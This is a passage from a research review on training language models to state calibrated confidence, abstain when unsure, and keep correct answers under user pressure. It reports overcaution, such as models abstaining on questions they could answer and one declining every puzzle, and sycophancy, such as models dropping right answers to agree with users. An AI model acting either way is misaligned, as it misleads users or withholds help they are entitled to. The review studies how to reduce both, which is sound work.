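| Ordinary PPO | 0.30 | 64% | 0.34 | 63% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.35 | 64% | 0.33 | 64% |
| PPO-M | 0.26 | 66% | 0.27 | 63% |
| PPO-C | 0.21 | 66% | 0.30 | 64% |

Both methods reduced calibration error without reducing average accuracy, and their scores on two benchmarks of general chat quality stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

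The first two rows bear on the critics' claim that preference training makes models overconfident. Leng and colleagues state that calibration was worse after ordinary PPO than after SFT, but their results are mixed. Across both models, with and without reasoning, ordinary PPO had a lower ECE than SFT in 13 of 24 comparisons. They also show that, on one set of questions, models tuned with PPO or DPO gave mostly high confidence scores, while the SFT versions used a wider range. Confidence could rise without consistently worsening ECE because accuracy generally rose too.

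The methods did less to help models give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. For Llama 3, the average AUROC was about 58% after ordinary PPO and 57% to 58% after PPO-M and PPO-C, so ECE fell because the model became less confident overall. For Mistral, the average AUROC rose from 56% to about 60%.

A version of PPO-M for DPO did better on this measure, raising Mistral's average AUROC from 56% to 66% and lowering its ECE from 0.33 to 0.18. But ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs, without confidence scores, lowered the ECE to 0.24. More than half of the improvement in ECE therefore came from additional preference training, which critics blame for overconfidence.

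Neither method specifically rewards a model for stating 70% confidence when its answer has a 70% chance of being right. In PPO-C, the reward rises or falls linearly with confidence, so the model earns the most by stating 100% whenever its expected score is above average and 0% whenever it is below. PPO-M trains the reward model only to distinguish high confidence from low. Either method can still correct a model that always states 90%.

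### Doubt in the prose

A calibrated confidence number doesn't help users if they never see it or if the text around it sounds certain. In one example from Damani and colleagues, the models were asked who won an oceanography award in 2018. The RLCR model gave a wrong name with no hedge in the answer, followed by an analysis that described the person as not well known in the field and a confidence of 25%. The ordinary RLVR model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. An app that displayed only the answers would make the two models look equally sure, and in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements as much as on emphatic ones.

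An earlier method trains the wording itself. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had a language model write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model acted as a listener and decided whether to believe each answer. The researchers hid the answer itself from the listener, so it had to judge by the wording, such as hedges, details and tone. They then ranked the answers in this order to make pairs for DPO:

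1. Right answers that the listener believed, and wrong answers that it doubted.
2. Right answers that it doubted.
3. Wrong answers that it believed.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model hedged more on wrong answers and added more detail to right ones. The AUROC of the listener's belief rose from 54% to 74%. Training on correctness alone, without the listener, raised it to only 58%.

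Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the model on people. Five crowd-workers accepted or rejected the original and trained models' answers to 100 questions. On questions whose answers they didn't already know, the workers accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong answers but only 17 of the trained model's 41. They accepted about as many right answers from the trained model as from the original, 30 of 37 compared with 31 of 37.

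With so few workers and questions, the size of the effect is uncertain, and hedging may not explain all of it. In a larger automated test, the trained model declined to answer 25% of questions, up from less than 1%. People would naturally reject "I don't know" as an answer to a trivia question, so some of the improvement probably came from these responses. The training also affected the model's tone. It added "Duh" after correctly answering, with a claimed confidence of 100%, which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place in.

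### What the methods need and how far they carry over

| Method | What training requires | Evidence beyond the training tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Checkable answers | ECE about half that of ordinary RLVR, but uneven | Similar to ordinary RLVR in one study, lower in another |
| DCPO | Checkable answers and several attempts at each question | New problems in mathematics and programming, but no new subjects | Similar to ordinary RLVR |
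| PPO-M | Preference pairs and a retrained reward model | Lower ECE than ordinary PPO on nearly all tests, after training on general prompts | Similar to ordinary PPO |
| PPO-C | An existing reward model | Lower ECE than ordinary PPO on all tests, after training on general prompts | Similar to ordinary PPO |
| LACIE | Known answers and a listener model | More truthful but less informative on questions about misconceptions | Similar on the questions it answered |

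When correct answers are known, fine-tuning on them is an alternative to rewarding accurate confidence. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way after its reinforcement learning, and reduced its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. They measured confidence from token probabilities, so users would not see the improvement unless an app displayed those probabilities.

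Some evidence supports three replies to the objection about conversation that can't be checked. One is to train models on questions with known answers and hope that they also express accurate confidence in such conversation. RLCR's results on unfamiliar questions partly support this, but those questions also had right answers, and the model's confidence was far off on the easiest and hardest sets.

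Another approach, used by PPO-M and PPO-C, is to replace the answer key with a reward model. The model then learns how likely its answer is to score well with the reward model, which can differ from how likely it is to be true. If the reward model gives a flattering falsehood a high score, both methods encourage the model to state it with high confidence. Leng and colleagues used six tests, all with known answers, so their results can't show how the methods affect confidence in advice or opinions.

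The third approach is to train the model on how a listener reacts to its answers. This extends calibration from numbers to ordinary prose, but LACIE still used known answers to decide when the listener should have believed the model. The method could teach a chatbot to sound unsure about a bridge's opening date, but advice about a family quarrel has no right answer to train on.

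## Trials of training models to abstain or to hold a correct answer

When a model gives a confidence figure, the user has to decide whether, say, 60% is good enough. Developers can also train the model to make that decision itself, so that it withholds answers that are probably wrong, and to keep correct answers that a user disputes without good reason. If this training goes too far, the model may learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer correctly, or to keep wrong answers when users correct them.

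### Teaching a model what it doesn't know

To train a model to admit ignorance, developers first have to find out which questions it can answer. In *Alignment for Honesty* (2024), researchers asked the model each training question several times. If enough of its answers were right, they counted the question as known and kept a correct answer as the training example. For the other questions, they replaced the answer with an admission that the model didn't know. They then trained the model on these responses with supervised fine-tuning.

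The cut-off for what counts as knowledge determines how cautious the model becomes. If one right answer in ten is enough, the model learns to answer questions it usually gets wrong, but if nine in ten are required, it learns to withhold many answers that would probably have been right.

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, used ordinary text instead of labelled questions. They added a token that means "I don't know" to a base model's vocabulary and continued its pre-training. Normally the training target gives 100% probability to the token that actually comes next. In this method, whenever the model's top prediction is wrong, part of the target moves to the new token. That part is

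½ × (1 − probability of the right token ÷ probability of the top token).

Suppose a model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" at 60% and "France" at 15%. The training target moves ½ × (1 − 15/60), or 37.5%, of the probability from "France" to the new "I don't know" token, leaving 62.5% on "France". The share moved can never exceed one half, so the target never gives the new token a higher probability than the right answer. When the model's top prediction is right, an extra penalty discourages it from giving the new token any probability.

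The original model answered every question. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, converted into shares of all questions. In the first three sets, the model has to complete factual sentences.

| Share of all questions (%) | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 48.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 16.5 |
| T-REx | 71.2 | 65.5 | 28.8 | 8.5 |
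| SQuAD | 45.8 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 19.7 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 20.5 | 64.5 | 5.7 |

On TriviaQA, errors fell by more than half with no overall loss of right answers. But on PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, the model lost 42% of its right answers, so the paper's claim of only a small loss of knowledge doesn't hold for every dataset.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which discarded the original model's answer if its first token had a low probability. This lost a similar number of right answers. On PopQA, 20.6% of answers were still right, but 11.3% were wrong, about twice as many as with the new token. The new token therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than a probability cut-off. The new token didn't work in the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, which lost most of their right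 answers. All these results are for models without preference training, so they can't show whether models would still abstain after it.

### Graded penalties for wrong answers

Later researchers trained models to abstain using reinforcement learning, which lets a developer directly set how much worse a wrong answer scores than no answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tested whether a prompt alone could get models to abstain. They gave 11 leading models questions from school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompt said that a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points.

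The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Raising the deduction for wrong answers made almost no difference. With a deduction of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points, while a model that never answers scores 0. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were no better, and some were among the least responsive to the deduction. Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with a system prompt, but they mostly used questions with a visible defect, such as a missing fact. The questions in this test had no such defects, so the models had to judge whether they could answer correctly.

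The researchers then changed the reward in RLVR so that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. Kalai and colleagues proposed this negative marking for tests. It makes answering worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ).

The team trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model had to work out from the islanders' statements who was a knight and who was a knave. Two-thirds of the puzzles were easy and one-third were hard. The team trained a separate model for each penalty and kept the other settings almost identical.

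| Penalty (λ) | Confidence needed to answer | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 82% | about 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 77.5% | under 2% |
| 2 | 67% | at least 62% | under 2% |
| 5 | 83% | at least 62% | under 2% |
| 10 | 91% | at least 55% | under 1% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 0% |

The minimums in the third column come from the average rewards that Mohamadi and colleagues report, because a model's share of right answers is always at least as high as its average reward.

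A penalty of 1 was worthwhile. Compared with no penalty, it removed about 13 wrong answers per 100 puzzles and 4 or 5 right ones. The model abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, so it had learned to tell them apart. Increasing the penalty further was a worse trade-off. If formatting errors were rare, the model trained with a penalty of 10 got at most 68% of the puzzles right. Compared with a penalty of 1, it gave at most two fewer wrong answers per 100 puzzles and at least nine fewer right ones. The larger penalty may be worthwhile in medicine, where an error can do far more harm than a missing answer, but hardly in homework help.

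With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle, which gave it a reward of 0. It would have scored higher by answering as the model trained with a penalty of 10 did. That model averaged at least 0.55, so penalties lowered its average by at most 0.45 per puzzle, and doubling them would still have left it with at least 0.10. The model trained with a penalty of 20 may have become stuck early in training, when it could not yet solve many puzzles and abstaining was safest. Once every attempt at a puzzle ends in an abstention, the algorithm has no better attempt to learn from.

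### Using abstention to pass questions on

An abstention can still be useful as a signal to try another model. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged five of their models in a cascade. The most cautious model, trained with a penalty of 10, received each puzzle first. If it abstained, the puzzle went to the model trained with a penalty of 5, then to those with penalties of 2, 1 and 0. The cascade got 88% of the puzzles right, compared with about 82% for the model without a penalty, and used 2.2 queries per puzzle on average.

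The last model almost never abstains, so the cascade turns most of the abstentions back into guesses, and up to 12% of its final answers may be wrong. The cascade improves accuracy but loses most of the reduction in errors. To keep that reduction, a developer would have to stop the cascade earlier and pass the remaining puzzles to a person.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the same model again whenever it abstained. This raised the share of puzzles solved by the model trained with a penalty of 1 from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it solved at least two-thirds of the puzzles it had failed to solve at first. Many of its abstentions were therefore on puzzles it could solve, and whether it abstained depended on which line of reasoning it happened to try.

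All of this evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle. A model that fails such a puzzle has made a mistake in reasoning, which trying again can fix. But trying again can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as the date of an obscure bridge.

### A penalty for agreement

A model that has the right answer but gives it up to agree with the user needs a different remedy. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward in RLHF so that training doesn't make the model endorse users' false beliefs more often than it did before. Many models would meet this condition, including the starting model, so they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. This choice preserves as much as possible of what the training was meant to teach.

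They prove that only one policy meets this description, and that developers can reach it by subtracting an agreement penalty from the reward. In the example about muscle turning into fat, endorsing the user's false belief scores 0.5 more than correcting it, and ordinary training with a β of 2 raises the endorsement rate from 40% to 64%. A penalty of 0.5 on each endorsement cancels that advantage and keeps the rate at 40%, while a smaller penalty would let it rise.

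When answers of the same kind get different scores, the average gap is no longer the right penalty. For a single prompt, the formula for RLHF implies a penalty of

(1/β) × log(average of exp(β × reward) over agreeing answers ÷ the same average over correcting answers),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth scores 3. The average gap is 0.7, but with a β of 0.5 the penalty only has to be 0.40, because the excellent correction already offsets part of the bias. With a β of 2, no penalty is needed, since training reduces agreement anyway.

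The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what the model already has. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3, after SFT, gave in 97.5% of the time when a user proposed a wrong answer, and the penalty would leave that rate almost unchanged. It also applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, so developers have to identify those prompts. Penalising agreement everywhere would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

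Shapira and colleagues present the penalty as a mathematical result. The experiments they summarise measure how often rewards favour agreement and how this changes a model's behaviour. They list no trial of a model trained with the penalty.

### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

An older approach changes the training examples instead of the reward. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, fine-tuned models on generated prompts in which a user gives an opinion on a claim. The opinion was unrelated to whether the claim was true, and the example answer always matched the truth. According to *Pressure, What Pressure?*, what models learn this way carries over poorly to other forms of pressure.

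Another weakness of the design is that if users' opinions are never informative during training, a model does best by ignoring them. But real users are sometimes right, and they know things about their own lives and work that a model doesn't. A model that ignored every user's opinion would score well on an evaluation that included only mistaken users.

Several newer studies leave this possibility open. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to give the same answer whether or not the user favours a wrong option. The paper checked for side effects by measuring accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, where no user offers a correction.

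In October 2026, Gazzetta.gr's *Μεταπτυχιακός φοιτητής βρήκε τρόπο να περιορίσει τα ψέματα και την κολακεία* reported on Training-Free Task Vectors, a method that changes a model's internal features without retraining it. According to the article, the method lowered a sycophancy score for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 92 to 15 out of 100, while general knowledge and mathematics stayed largely stable. The article mentions no test with users who were right, so a model that rejected users' correct claims as well as their false ones could have produced the same figures.

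Developers can include such users in the training data. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) built 1,000 preference pairs, two from each of about 500 trivia questions. In one, the user believes a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrects it. In the other, the user believes the right answer and the preferred reply agrees. A model that always disagreed would get half the pairs wrong.

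### Whether models still accept good corrections

Studies that measured both behaviours support the worry about stubbornness. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 questions that a model had first answered incorrectly. The user then suggested the right answer but added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these suggestions. Models trained with the paper's own method, SMART, which rewards reasoning, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

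Hesitant suggestions with no source are weak evidence, so a model could reasonably reject some of them. The test also includes no wrong suggestions, so a model that always deferred would score 100%. But SMART also did well in the same study's separate test of resistance to wrong suggestions, so its higher acceptance did not come from always deferring.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models both to hold right answers and to give up wrong ones. They had two small models debate trivia questions and recorded how each conversation would have continued after different replies. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer that followed from it. They used pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies as training data for SFT and then DPO, with equal numbers of pairs rewarding each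 behavior.

For comparison, the researchers also trained models on only one kind of pair. The table shows results averaged over three training runs of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the first test, another model argued for a falsehood over several turns. In the second, the user replied to each trivia answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Training | Adopted the falsehood | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after the challenge |
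|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The model trained only to resist had lost 29 points of accuracy before anyone challenged it. The challenge barely changed its accuracy, so it would look excellent in a test that counted only that change. The three runs differed widely, so the training may have failed badly in some and not in others.

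Both of these tests favour resistance, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also built a balanced one. In half the conversations the model should keep a right answer, and in the other half it should switch to one. A model that always resists or always gives in scores 50%. The three original models averaged 48.9%, no better than that. Balanced training raised the average to 63.9%, while training models only to resist or only to accept made them worse at the other. The improvement is modest, since the models with balanced training still made the wrong choice more than a third of the time.

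Whether a trained model switched answers depended mainly on the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed one, and less on how confidently the other speaker worded the proposal. This is a sensible rule for responding to an opinion offered without evidence, but it offers no protection when the model gives a false answer a high probability.

### How often the two aims conflict

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the conflict. It measured how often four tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave up a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note that supported the right one. The questions covered misconceptions, obscure facts, algebra and fact-checking.

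Before any further training, the models gave up 17% to 74% of their right answers under pressure, and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones after reading the note. The correction rate fell by 7 to 15 points when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. The models seem to have treated the user's opinion as a weaker source, since purely sycophantic models would have responded to it more.

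The researchers then used DPO to train each model to keep right answers under pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. These are the changes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in percentage points:

| | Gave in, trained to resist | Accepted evidence, trained to resist | Gave in, trained on both | Accepted evidence, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
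| Obscure facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Factual claims (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model only to resist made it much less likely to accept evidence about factual claims and somewhat less likely to do so for algebra, but more likely to accept evidence about obscure facts. Across the two Llama models and Gemma, training to resist reduced yielding in all 12 combinations of model and question set. In nine of the 12, it also made the model less likely to accept at least one kind of evidence.

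Training on both aims reduced yielding and improved at least one measure of accepting evidence in 10 of 16 combinations. Three of the other six were from Qwen3, which had given in least often before training. Training Qwen3 to resist made it give in more on all four question sets. SFT on the preferred responses, similar to the method of Wei and colleagues, had the same conflict.

The notes always supported the right answer, so a model that believed every note would have a perfect score for accepting evidence. The study therefore provides only limited evidence about judgement. Yang and Yeung's experiment partly addressed this by varying how reliable the source was.

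### Why the conflict might arise

To find out why one behaviour affects the other, Ma, Zou and colleagues looked for the parts of each model most involved in giving in to pressure and in accepting evidence. On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of the top 50 attention heads were the same for both. The average changes in the models' activations for the two behaviours also pointed in similar directions. If the same parts produce both behaviours, training that weakens one may weaken the other.

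The overlap may look larger than it is because the researchers compared each kind of message with no second message. Parts of the model that react to any further message would therefore appear on both lists. Comparing each kind with a neutral follow-up instead, such as a request to repeat the answer, would have shown how much of the overlap was specific to changing an answer.

The researchers also tried to change the two behaviours separately by adding directions to the models' activations while the models answered. At first, 5 of 36 settings made the model accept evidence more often without making it give in more. After the researchers removed what the two directions had in common, 10 settings did so. In the best of these for Llama 3.1, the model gave in 9.4 points less often and accepted the reference notes 4.5 points more often. This suggests that the behaviours can be separated to some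 degree, although the researchers tested the method only on TruthfulQA.

### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

*Pressure, What Pressure?* uses a reward designed to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of evidence. For each question, its researchers wrote two passages supporting opposite positions and recorded the model's answer to each without pressure. During training, the prompt also included a supposed authority who endorsed one of the positions. The reward favoured answers that stayed close to the model's unpressured answer for the same passage.

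Suppose an expert insists that a bridge opened in 1932. The model gets a higher reward for saying 1932 if the passage supports 1932, and for saying 1934 if the passage supports 1934, so repeating one answer regardless of the passage is a poor strategy. Other parts of the reward encourage the model to take a clear position and penalise agreement with the expert, because a vague answer could otherwise score fairly well.

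Training improved both behaviours in nearly all of the seven models tested. The average share of answers that kept their position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on questions of opinion. The models rarely gave in before training, so there was little room for improvement. A score for how strongly answers differed between opposing passages rose in every model, for example from 0.30 to 0.42 for Llama 3.1 on factual questions.

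The researchers also removed one part of the reward at a time. Removing the part that rewards resistance made answers drift about five times as much under pressure but hardly changed the score for using the passage. Removing the part that rewards adopting the passage's position lowered that score from 0.42 to 0.24, while drift under pressure stayed low. If these results hold up, resistance and openness to evidence depend on different parts of the reward.

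The same automatic judge supplied both the reward and the main test scores, so the models may partly have learned to score well with that judge. Some of the published numbers also can't be right. One score for using the passage is negative (−0.78), although it is an average of probabilities. After training, Llama 3.1's results for factual and opinion questions are identical to four decimal places on all four measures.

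A separate benchmark gives some independent support for the gain in resistance. Five trained models picked a wrong answer suggested by the user 53–64% of the time, down from 69–80%. The benchmark did not test whether they still accepted correct suggestions. Training did not make the models better at questioning a user's framing of a problem or judging a user's conduct, which the researchers attribute to the training's focus on appeals to authority.

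### Instructions and room to reason

Prompting may achieve some of the same balance without training. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested prompts on six models. Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking it to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. This second prompt directs the model to check whether its answer changes only with the user's opinion, which would mean the answer doesn't rest on evidence.

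*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a bare challenge such as "are you sure?" can help a model correct its own mistakes if it has space to reason before it answers. The challenge contains almost no evidence, but it prompts the model to check its work. Training a model to disregard every such challenge could therefore stop it from checking its work as well as from giving up correct answers. A test that allows only one-letter replies, like the one Blank and colleagues used, would be poorly suited to detecting that loss.
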